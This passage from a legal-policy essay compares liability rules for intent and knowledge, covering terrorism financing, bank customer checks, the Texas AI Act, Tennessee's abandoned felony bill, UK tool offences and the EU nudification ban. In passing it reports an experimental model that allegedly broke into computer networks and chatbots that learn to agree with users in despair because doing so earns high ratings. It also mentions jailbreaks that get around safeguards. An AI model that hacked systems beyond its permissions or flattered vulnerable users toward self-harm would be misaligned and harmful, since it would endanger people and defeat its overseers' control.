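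That is an exaggeration, because the judges still required knowledge, and they found evidence of it in internal documents and the heavy press coverage of atrocities in Syria. But Gide has a point about what the defendants were found to know. The court took a law about how money will be used and applied it much as American courts apply 2339B, which is about who receives it. This matters little in a case about ISIS, which was fighting a war and murdering civilians at the time. Inferring the use from the recipient would be harder with a movement that spends most of its budget on hospitals. All the defendants appealed on April 28, so a higher court may narrow the ruling.

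The company was fined €1.125 million for financing terrorism. This was the legal maximum, but only about a fifth of what the court found it had paid the groups. It was also fined €4.57 million for violating sanctions, which it owes jointly with other defendants. For the executives, prison was a more serious threat than fines.

### General awareness of bad users

Lafarge dealt with ISIS through middlemen it had chosen. A company with millions of customers may know that some of them are terrorists without knowing which ones, and American courts have been unwilling to treat such a company as helping the terrorists.

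On January 1, 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and ISIS claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under the Antiterrorism Act, which since 2016 has allowed suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The relatives alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS posts, and that the companies did too little to remove those posts.

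In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), all nine justices ruled for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack itself. The companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched its posts with users the same way they matched cooking videos. The Court worried that a looser standard would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods, however remote.

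Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that *Taamneh* contrasts sharply with *Humanitarian Law Project*, which the *Taamneh* opinion doesn't mention. The two cases interpret different laws. Section 2339B punishes giving material support to a group the defendant knows is terrorist, even if no attack follows. The civil provision in *Taamneh* makes a defendant share responsibility for a particular attack, so the plaintiff must show that the defendant was much more closely connected to it.

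The blog also says that *Taamneh* probably protects banks less than it protects platforms. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed victims of Hezbollah rockets to sue a Lebanese bank for aiding and abetting. A court could reach the same result after *Taamneh*, because banks generally know more about their customers than social networks know about their users.

### Does Cox v. Sony change this?

Record companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

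In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was tailored to it.

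The majority relied on copyright cases and did not cite *Taamneh*, so the decision doesn't directly change terrorism law. Its test for liability is also stricter than the one in *Taamneh*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that, under the new rule, an internet provider could sell a connection to a customer who says a rival provider cut him off for piracy, and not be liable for his later piracy.

Sotomayor, writing for herself and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have decided the case under *Taamneh*. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable even without wanting the shooting. She contrasted that example with *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which the Court accepted that gun makers knew some dealers were selling to Mexican cartels. Mexico lost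 because it had not identified particular illegal sales or shown that the makers knew which dealers were responsible. Cox also lacked specific knowledge, because a notice identified only the connection, not who was using it.

An AI company that hosts its own model may know more than Cox did, since it can see what an account asks for. That extra knowledge would matter under Sotomayor's approach, but under the majority's it would make no difference to a copyright claim unless the company had encouraged the misuse or tailored its service to it.

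A legislature can still choose knowledge as a trigger. These cases concern how far courts will extend liability for someone else's wrong, and the *Cox* majority observed that Congress ordinarily creates such liability expressly. It did so in 2339B. The export regulations likewise make a single notice letter binding on an exporter, though 163,148 private notices created no duty for Cox.

### How banks are made to know

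A rule about recipients is little use if the person handling the money doesn't know who the recipients are. Article 18 of the 1999 convention therefore requires countries to make financial institutions identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

In the United States, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. It also checks names against government lists, including the Treasury's sanctions list. The Treasury can fine a bank for a prohibited payment under strict liability, whether or not the bank knew the payment was prohibited, so banks buy software that flags even approximate matches.

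The bank then monitors the account. It must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect", for example, that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. This standard is much lower than the knowledge needed for a conviction. The duty resembles the one that follows a red flag in export control, but the bank must tell the government and may not tell the customer. If the bank becomes aware that it holds a designated group's funds, section 2339B requires it to keep and report them. A bank that knowingly fails to do so faces a civil penalty of $50,000 or twice the amount it was required to keep, whichever is greater.

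Prosecutors can also act against a bank that avoids finding out who receives the money. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate monitoring program, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. The case concerned drug money and other crime rather than terrorism, but the same duty to monitor applies to both.

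FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. Banks have an incentive to file too many, because the law protects them from lawsuits over a report, while missing a real criminal can be very expensive.

It is harder to say how useful the reports are. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, only 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and the 4% figure excludes cases where investigators searched the database without contacting the bank. FinCEN has reported that about a fifth of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations in fiscal year 2022 had a direct link to reports from financial institutions.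 That is a respectable share, though it doesn't show how many of those cases would have failed without the reports.

The system is worst at catching cheap plots. The staff of the 9/11 Commission found that no bank had filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, and that their transactions gave banks little reason to file one. The plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, and an attack with a knife or a rented van costs far less.

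The 19 banks in the survey spent about $2.4 billion a year on this work and employed more than 14,000 people to do it. Small banks spend proportionally more. In a study of 11 banks, the Government Accountability Office estimated that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest in 2018 and less than 1% at the three largest.

Lawful customers also suffer, because a bank can avoid the risk by refusing a whole category of business. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of Somali transfer companies. Families in Somalia relied on that money for food. The bank could decide that the companies' fees weren't worth the risk without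 believing that any particular company was financing terrorists.

### Customer checks for computing power

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies adopt a version of the banks' "know your customer" rules. Providers would verify the identity of anyone buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Their scheme combines the two kinds of trigger, since the amount of computing power a customer buys determines whether the provider must check them.

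The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report when they knew that one was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The remote access rule of November 2026 requires customer checks, but it targets Chinese companies, not terrorists.

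Banks also check customers against terrorism and sanctions lists. A cloud company can use the same lists, which might stop an organization like ISIS from opening an account under its own name. But the lists would not help it identify an unlisted person with a motive to do harm, such as a graduate student with a grudge, even if it checked that person's passport.

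## The Texas law on AI built to cause harm

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes. It covers the case of a company that builds a harmful AI system itself, which checking customers against a list does not address.

The Act has no compute or capability threshold. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which includes both a small firm's résumé filter and a frontier model. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes something Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. Nearly every AI company is subject to the Act, so whether a company violates one of the main bans depends on what it intends.

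### Four wordings of intent

The bans are in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's business code. Section 552.052 forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

This is a purpose standard. Suppose a company learns that its companion chatbot has talked several users into hurting themselves, and it leaves the chatbot alone because fixing it would reduce use. The company knows about the harm and is arguably reckless, but it isn't trying to cause it, so it probably hasn't violated the section. It would have violated the section by training the chatbot to push users toward suicide.

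The verbs "incite" and "encourage" narrow the section further. A model that gives a recipe to someone who has already decided to poison a neighbor helps that person, but doesn't obviously incite or encourage them. Most of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns this kind of help.

Sections 552.055 and 552.057 use a stricter test, "sole intent". Section 552.055 bans developing or deploying AI with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution. Most of those rights restrict only governments, so a private company would rarely violate this section. Section 552.057 bans developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing or distributing, or helping to produce or distribute, child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes.

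An ordinary purpose standard requires only one unlawful aim, even if the person also had lawful ones. "Sole intent" seems to require the state to rule out every other aim. If the maker of an app that removes the clothes from photos of real people claimed that its only intent was to make money, a court would probably treat profit as a motive, since otherwise no business could violate the section. The maker would have a much better defense if the app also let customers try on swimsuits and some of them really used it for that. The developer of a general-purpose model could always point to another aim.

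Section 552.057 also bans chatbots that describe sexual conduct while imitating a child. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) lists this ban under "sole intent", but the statute only requires that a person "intentionally develop or distribute" such a system. The statute doesn't specify what the intent must cover. If it covers only the act of developing, the maker of any role-play chatbot that users can steer into such a conversation could be liable. If it also covers the conversations, the ban applies only to companies that wanted them.

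Section 552.056 bans AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the section, a disparate impact, meaning an unequal effect, "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. If a hiring tool rejects women twice as often as men, the state needs other evidence too, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer women. The words "by itself" still allow the state to use the rejection rates as supporting evidence. Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, contrasts this with New York City's law on automated hiring, which doesn't require proof of intent.

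Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, points out a tension in the Act. The Act requires courts to read it broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", which is the language of negligence. But courts usually let a specific clause prevail over a general one, so a developer whose product is unintentionally biased probably has the better argument.

Two more bans, on social scoring and on some uses of biometric data, apply only to government bodies.

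### From reasonable care to intent

The Act began as a very different bill. In 2024, state representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, sent interested groups a 41-page draft, according to GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. The draft, titled the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, focused on "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. It would have required companies using these systems to assess their impact twice a year.

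| Subject | 2024 draft | Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Manipulation | Deceptive techniques with the "objective or the effect" of distorting behavior, where significant harm is likely | Intentional aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime |
| Illegal sexual images | A system that makes them or "is capable of" making them | Sole intent to make or distribute them |
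| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Highest fine per violation | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general and affected consumers | Attorney general |

The draft used a negligence standard for discrimination and a capability threshold for sexual images. Read literally, the image rule would have banned most good image generators, because a determined user can often get one to produce illegal images.

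Critics attacked the version of the bill that Capriglione filed in December 2024. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) argued that the bill copied the European Union's approach, would be the strictest state AI law in the country and would raise costs for Texas businesses using AI. Meyer's *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (2025) reported warnings that it could "stall" American progress in AI.

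Capriglione filed a much narrower bill in March 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the final version on June 22. Driscoll attributes the change to industry pressure and the Trump administration's opposition to heavy regulation.

The best argument for the earlier approach is that losing a job or a loan to a biased system does the same harm whether or not anyone intended the bias. The draft's stated purposes included protection from risks that were "unknown but reasonably foreseeable", and an intent test gives no such protection. In favor of the final law, Driscoll argues that it leaves businesses room to operate and is more likely to survive federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Driscoll thinks a law that bans harmful conduct is harder to challenge than one that requires bias tests. Sidley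 Austin's lawyers are less sure that the Texas law is safe from a federal challenge.

According to Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025), the Act largely bans things that are illegal even without AI. Honest companies can therefore comply at little cost, but the Act also adds little protection.

The critics were right about the image rule, but the legislature could have replaced it with a knowledge standard, such as a ban on continuing to distribute a system after learning that it regularly produces illegal images. Instead it chose "sole intent", which is close to the opposite extreme from the original rule.

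### What the attorney general can demand

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. Consumers can complain on the office's website, and a complaint allows the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over information before any lawsuit. Ferraro and Saber note that one unsworn complaint is enough and that the attorney general needs no reasonable suspicion. The 2024 draft had required "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was breaking the law. The legislature made investigations easier by dropping that requirement, although it also made violations harder to prove.

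The attorney general can ask for a description of the system's purpose and intended use, its training data, its inputs and outputs, the measures the company uses to evaluate it, its known limitations, and its monitoring and safeguards. The attorney general can also ask for any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation.

Few companies will admit to a forbidden purpose, so the first item will seldom prove anything unless investigators compare it with the others. If a company describes its chatbot as a wellness coach but trained it on thousands of messages urging people to kill themselves, the training data is strong evidence of what the company wanted. Ferraro and Saber advise companies to record each system's intended purpose as protection against accusations that they had a forbidden one. A court should give that record less weight than what the company trained the system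 to do, especially if lawyers wrote the record.

Before suing, the attorney general must send a written notice that identifies the violation and then wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent another, the attorney general can't sue over it under the Act.

A grace period makes sense for a company that misunderstood a technical rule, but it makes little sense for one that set out to cause harm. A company that deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide could shut it down on the 59th day and argue that it had cured the violation. The attorney general could answer that some violations can't be cured, such as one that causes a death, but the Act doesn't specify which.

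The penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that can't be cured. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so a year at the highest rate would cost $14.6 million. That could ruin a small app maker but would be a minor expense for a frontier developer. The total could be much higher if a court counted each affected user as a separate violation, which the Act neither requires nor rules out.

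### Misuse by others and red-team testing

Section 552.105 gives a defendant several ways to avoid liability. One applies when "another person uses" the defendant's system in a manner the Act prohibits. This protects the developer of an ordinary chatbot if a customer uses it to urge strangers to commit crimes.

The Texas defense doesn't mention what the developer knew, so a developer that knows what its customer is doing and keeps serving that customer can apparently still use it. Under US export rules, by contrast, a pump maker needs a license once it knows that a buyer makes nerve gas. Read literally, the defense might even protect a company that built a system for a forbidden purpose and left its customers to carry it out, although a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

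A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback from others, state agency guidelines or testing. The Act expressly includes red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find out how it can go wrong. The defense gives companies a reason to test, but it fits badly with a law about intent, because a company doesn't need testing to learn its own intentions. It might help a large company that discovers one of its teams has built something forbidden. The Act doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, although a company that left the system running would presumably have trouble persuading a judge.

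A company also has a defense if it finds a violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ferraro and Saber treat following the framework as a defense in itself, but the law's text seems to require the internal discovery too.

The Act also presumes that every defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase looks like a leftover from the 2024 draft, which gave the same presumption to companies that had fulfilled the draft's duties.

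### Enforcement and the OpenAI lawsuit

According to Driscoll, Texas had sued nobody under the Act and collected no penalties by June 5, 2026. The state has been much more active under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an older consumer protection law. In September 2024 it settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised that its AI for hospitals made severe errors less than once in 100,000 uses. The state alleged that such accuracy claims were misleading.

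On October 23, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the complaint has two counts, one under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a state law on children's online safety. The complaint doesn't include a claim under the AI Act.

Some of the facts Texas alleges concern the harms in section 552.052. It alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". The complaint cites a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with Xanax. It also cites two mass shootings whose perpetrators had used the chatbot. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said that it works with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *Texas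 sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

Neither account of the lawsuit explains why Texas left out the AI Act, but the claims the state chose are easier to prove. Under section 552.052, Texas would have to show that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide or violence. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton's office accuses the company of pursuing growth "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT", which, even if true, shows knowledge but not purpose. For the deception claim, Texas can compare what OpenAI told the public with how ChatGPT behaved. According to Bracewell and Syed (2026) in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, the state believes it doesn't have to show that any consumer relied on a false statement or was harmed by it.

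The older law might also give Texas more control over future models. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and an order barring OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved outside evaluator clears it. If a judge granted the order, a law about misleading customers would create something close to a licensing system for one company.

In November 2026, Texas voters elected a new attorney general who has promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The new attorney general could bring the first case under the AI Act, but will still have to prove the intent the law requires.

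### A dangerous model that stays in the lab

Suppose a company in Austin trains a model, and its own tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company doesn't release the model but keeps training it to be more capable. The test reports prove that the company knows what the model can do. It still hasn't violated the Act, and releasing the model wouldn't violate it either, because the company doesn't aim to encourage anyone to do anything and none of the other bans concern weapons.

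Now suppose the founder wants the model to urge strangers to start an epidemic, and has said so in emails. The ban covers developing a system as well as deploying it, so the founder violates section 552.052 before anyone outside the company has used the model. But the attorney general can't seek a civil penalty over a system that "has not been deployed".

Before deployment, the Act blocks only actions "to collect a civil penalty". Ferraro and Saber conclude that the attorney general can't sue at all at that stage, but the Act separately allows the attorney general to ask a court for an order against further violations. Texas could therefore argue that a judge may stop the founder's project, though only after the 60-day notice. By then the training might be over, and the founder could have copied the model somewhere else.

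Texas would also have to find out about the project. The attorney general can demand documents under the Act only after someone files a complaint through the website for consumers, and the Act defines a consumer as a Texan acting in an individual or household context, not in a job. An engineer who saw the founder's emails at work might not qualify, and outsiders wouldn't know the model existed, so the attorney general might have to investigate under other laws.

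The Act also leaves unclear when a model counts as deployed. The 2024 draft defined "deploy" as putting a system into effect or commercializing it, and protected systems that were still isolated from customers. The final Act has neither provision, so a company that uses an unreleased model every day for its own research may or may not have deployed it.

Another gap is that section 552.052 covers AI that encourages a person to commit a crime, not AI that commits one itself. On August 3, 2026, the state attorneys general (2026) of Texas and 14 other states wrote to Altman about an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into several computer networks, which is generally a crime. They demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office, which is investigating under its own state's consumer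 protection laws. The attorneys general accused OpenAI of carelessness, saying it acted "without reasonable controls or oversight". The 2024 draft would not have helped much with that either, because its duty of care was about discrimination.

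## Offenses of building or training AI for a forbidden purpose

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (SB 1493), from December 2025, would have made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. Second-degree murder is in the same class, which carries a sentence of 15 to 60 years in Tennessee. SB 1493 would have punished offenders far more harshly than Texas does, and it would have applied earlier, during training. Texas can't collect a penalty over a harmful AI system until someone deploys it.

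The first two items on the list were to "encourage or otherwise support" suicide or criminal homicide. The words "otherwise support" would have covered a chatbot that gives a poisoner a recipe, which the Texas law probably doesn't. Most of the other items describe what popular chatbots do every day, such as giving emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being. Training the AI would have completed the crime, even if the company never released it. An "aggrieved" person could have sued for $150,000 without proving the amount of any loss, and a judge could have ordered the company to switch the AI off until the company fixed the problem.

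### What the trainer would have had to know

SB 1493 didn't define "knowingly". Under Tennessee's criminal code, a person knows that a result will follow if they are aware that their conduct is "reasonably certain" to cause it. That still leaves open what the trainer of an AI model would have had to know.

A court would probably reject the reading that the company only had to know it was training a model. Every developer knows that, so a company would be guilty if its chatbot encouraged a suicide that nobody there had wanted or foreseen. This comes close to strict liability for a crime that carries decades in prison. The reading also fits the ordinary meaning of "train to" badly, since a dog that bites the mail carrier wasn't necessarily trained to bite.

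A more natural reading is that the trainer must know what the training aims at. An engineer who, on a manager's orders, assembles thousands of messages praising suicide knows what they are for, even if he hopes the project fails. But chatbots often pick up bad behavior that nobody aimed at. For example, a company may reward a model for answers that users rate highly. If some users in despair give high ratings to answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree that life isn't worth living, even though the company aimed only to satisfy customers.

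The word could also mean knowing that the behavior will follow. A company would then be guilty if its tests had shown that this kind of training produces a chatbot that encourages suicide, and it went ahead anyway. But chatbots don't behave the same way every time. If the tests find that a chatbot encourages suicide in one of every ten thousand conversations, a company with millions of users can be nearly certain that it will do so with some of them. The bill set no frequency at which a rare failure counts as something the company trained the AI to do.

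| What happens | Must know it is training a model | Must know what the training aims at | Must know the behavior will follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds a companion app and trains it on affectionate conversations | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| A chatbot encourages a suicide, and nobody foresaw it | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A chatbot encourages a suicide, as tests of the same training method had predicted | Guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |

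On the most natural reading, the bill would have applied most readily to AI companions and least readily to chatbots that encourage suicide. Companies advertise AI companions as companions, so their purpose would be easy to prove. Hardly any company sets out to make a chatbot that talks people into killing themselves.

The National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that the ban on simulating a human being "describes the fundamental design" of modern chatbots. That seems right. The bill excluded customer service bots from its definition of a chatbot, but this may have had no effect, because the offense applied to training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined broadly enough to include them.

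The article also warned that companies making foundation models, which other firms adapt, could face prosecution for products they don't control. The bill limited this risk by counting the development of a large language model as training only if the developer "knows that the model will be used to teach the A.I." The wording doesn't settle whether the developer must know about a particular companion app or only that some customers build such apps, which every large developer knows.

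### How the felony became a study

The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended the bill, with amendments, in March 2026, and no member voted against it. On April 23 both chambers dropped the felony. According to Legilist's *SB 1493*, the Senate's version instead created an advisory council on AI, while the House's version ordered a study by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* records that the Senate accepted the House version by 26 votes to 4 and that the governor signed it on May 22. It became Public Chapter 1066, and the study is due by January 31, 2027.

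Neither these records nor TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) explains why legislators dropped the felony. The length of the list probably contributed, because the same legislature passed a narrow ban covering part of one item. Under that ban, a chatbot may not present itself as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional.

The plan also notes that developers "don't always know precisely how a chatbot might respond", which would complicate any law that depends on what developers know. Its summary of the original bill describes the crime as knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause one of several harms". The word "might" makes this description much broader than the bill's own text, so even the body studying the bill did not settle on its most natural reading.

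### Tools made for a crime

Other laws define the offense by what a tool is for. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offense covers both a model that people download and a website that runs one. The maximum sentence is five years. These provisions were not yet in force in the Act's text as of August 25, 2026.

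The intended targets are people who fine-tune an ordinary image model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, some of them sell the results, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. The training data in these cases is fairly clear evidence of what the model is for.

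The offense has no express intent requirement. "Made for use" could refer to the maker's aim or to how the generator is built, as with "designed to use" in the Biological Weapons Convention. People who possess or supply a generator have a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Makers don't have that defense. Its absence makes sense if "for use" already means that the maker had abuse images in mind, but would be harsh if a court looked only at how the model was built. Elsewhere in the same Act, the crime of running a website that helps abusers requires "the intention of facilitating" abuse, so a prosecutor could argue that Parliament meant to require less than intention for making a generator.

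The factsheet says the offense "will not criminalise AI developers". It also describes the crime as adapting, possessing or supplying a generator, omitting the Act's ban on making one. A factsheet doesn't bind a court, but the developer of a general-purpose image model is probably safe anyway. It would be strange to call such a model "made for" abuse images just because a few users can trick it into producing them.

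Legislators faced a similar problem with hacking tools 25 years earlier. A program that guesses passwords can help a criminal break into a system or help a company test its own security. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires member countries to ban making or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes, if the person also intends a criminal use. It exempts authorized testing. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, a standard similar to the "sole intent" test in Texas, but decided that this would be too hard to prove. They also rejected a ban on every tool that a criminal could use. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools.

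Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, criminalizes making, adapting or supplying any article "intending it to be used" for hacking. It is a separate crime to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way, even if the supplier does not want it to be. The maximum sentence is two years.

Adam Mudd, a British teenager, built and sold a service called Titanium Stresser, which knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Customers used it for about 1.7 million attacks, although its name suggested that they were testing their own sites. Mudd pleaded guilty to offenses that included one under section 3A, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to two years in youth detention.

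The "likely" offense worried security professionals, who share testing tools openly. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool is in wide legitimate use and how carefully the supplier considered who would receive it. Sending the tool to a vetted list of professionals counts much more in the supplier's favor than posting it for anyone. The guidance is sensible, but it leaves prosecutors to decide much of what the law means.

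### The EU ban on "nudification"

The European Union has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers general-purpose systems much more directly than the British offense does.

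This was partly a response to one such system, Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the demand for a ban to a scandal in late 2025 over Grok undressing people in photos. A ban only on tools made for that purpose would probably have missed Grok.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two ways a provider can break the ban by releasing a system. One is to release a system whose "intended purpose" is to make the forbidden images. The Act defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A regulator can therefore usually establish the purpose by reading the provider's website, and a provider that advertises an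 app as able to undress anyone has little basis for disputing it.

The other way applies regardless of purpose, if the system's design, training or abilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This combines a capability test with something close to negligence. A provider that never thought about the problem is liable if it should have done so. A provider with good enough safeguards is not liable, even if it knows its model can make these images.

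For providers, the ban depends mostly on whether they have adequate safeguards. A typical nudification app would fail the safeguards test too, so the purpose test mainly lets the regulator act without arguing over what safeguards would be adequate.

Purpose matters more for "deployers", meaning businesses and others who use a system professionally. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI in their private lives, so other laws have to cover a man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo.

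According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, safeguards can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or hears about. Like a notice letter, a report of abuse therefore creates a duty to act, but the report can come from anyone.

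AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German advocacy group, argued during the negotiations that companies with appropriate protections shouldn't be liable for misuse by others or for jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). It was especially worried about open-source developers. The final law follows this advice only partly, because it requires safeguards to take account of foreseeable jailbreaks. It also covers open-source systems, although what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the model, since a developer can't recall files that many people have already copied.

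It is too early to judge how well the ban works. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still available in the EU on December 3. The Commission has been questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Providers don't yet have final official guidance on which safeguards are enough, because the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

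The fines are a much bigger threat to large companies than to nudification apps. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a nudification site with €1 million in yearly turnover would pay at most €70,000.

### Which wordings reach a general-purpose model

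These laws don't deal with biological weapons, but a legislature could borrow their wording. A frontier developer trying to build a model that is good at everything, including biology, could end up with one that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Because the developer was aiming at general ability, the Budapest Convention's "primarily" would not cover this case, and "made or adapted for use" probably wouldn't either. "Knowingly train" wouldn't cover it if the trainer must know that the training aims at the behavior.

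Section 3A's "believing that it is likely" standard might cover the developer once it supplied the model. That would depend on whether a court considered each customer separately, any one of whom is very unlikely to be making a weapon, or all of them together.

The EU's wording would fit best. It would cover the developer if its model reliably gave such help and its safeguards were poor, without requiring proof of what the developer wanted. But the wording works for images partly because anyone can check the result by looking at it. Checking whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous virus takes experts, and the most direct test, following them, would be a crime. "State of the art" is also a weak standard if the whole industry's safeguards are bad.

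The EU ban doesn't apply to research, testing or development before release, and its preamble expressly leaves providers free to develop the underlying capability. But a company can "put into service" a system by using it itself in the EU for its intended purpose, so keeping a model in-house would not always avoid the ban. To cover a general-purpose model still in training, a legislature would need something closer to Tennessee's abandoned felony, with "knowingly" meaning that the developer knows what its training will produce.

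## Two 2026 bills that turn on recklessness

Developers rarely know exactly what a training run will produce, but their tests may reveal a risk. Two American bills from 2026 address developers that see such a risk and go ahead, using the standard of recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An Illinois bill would protect developers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly, while a federal bill could send reckless developers to prison even if their models hurt nobody.

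### The Illinois shield

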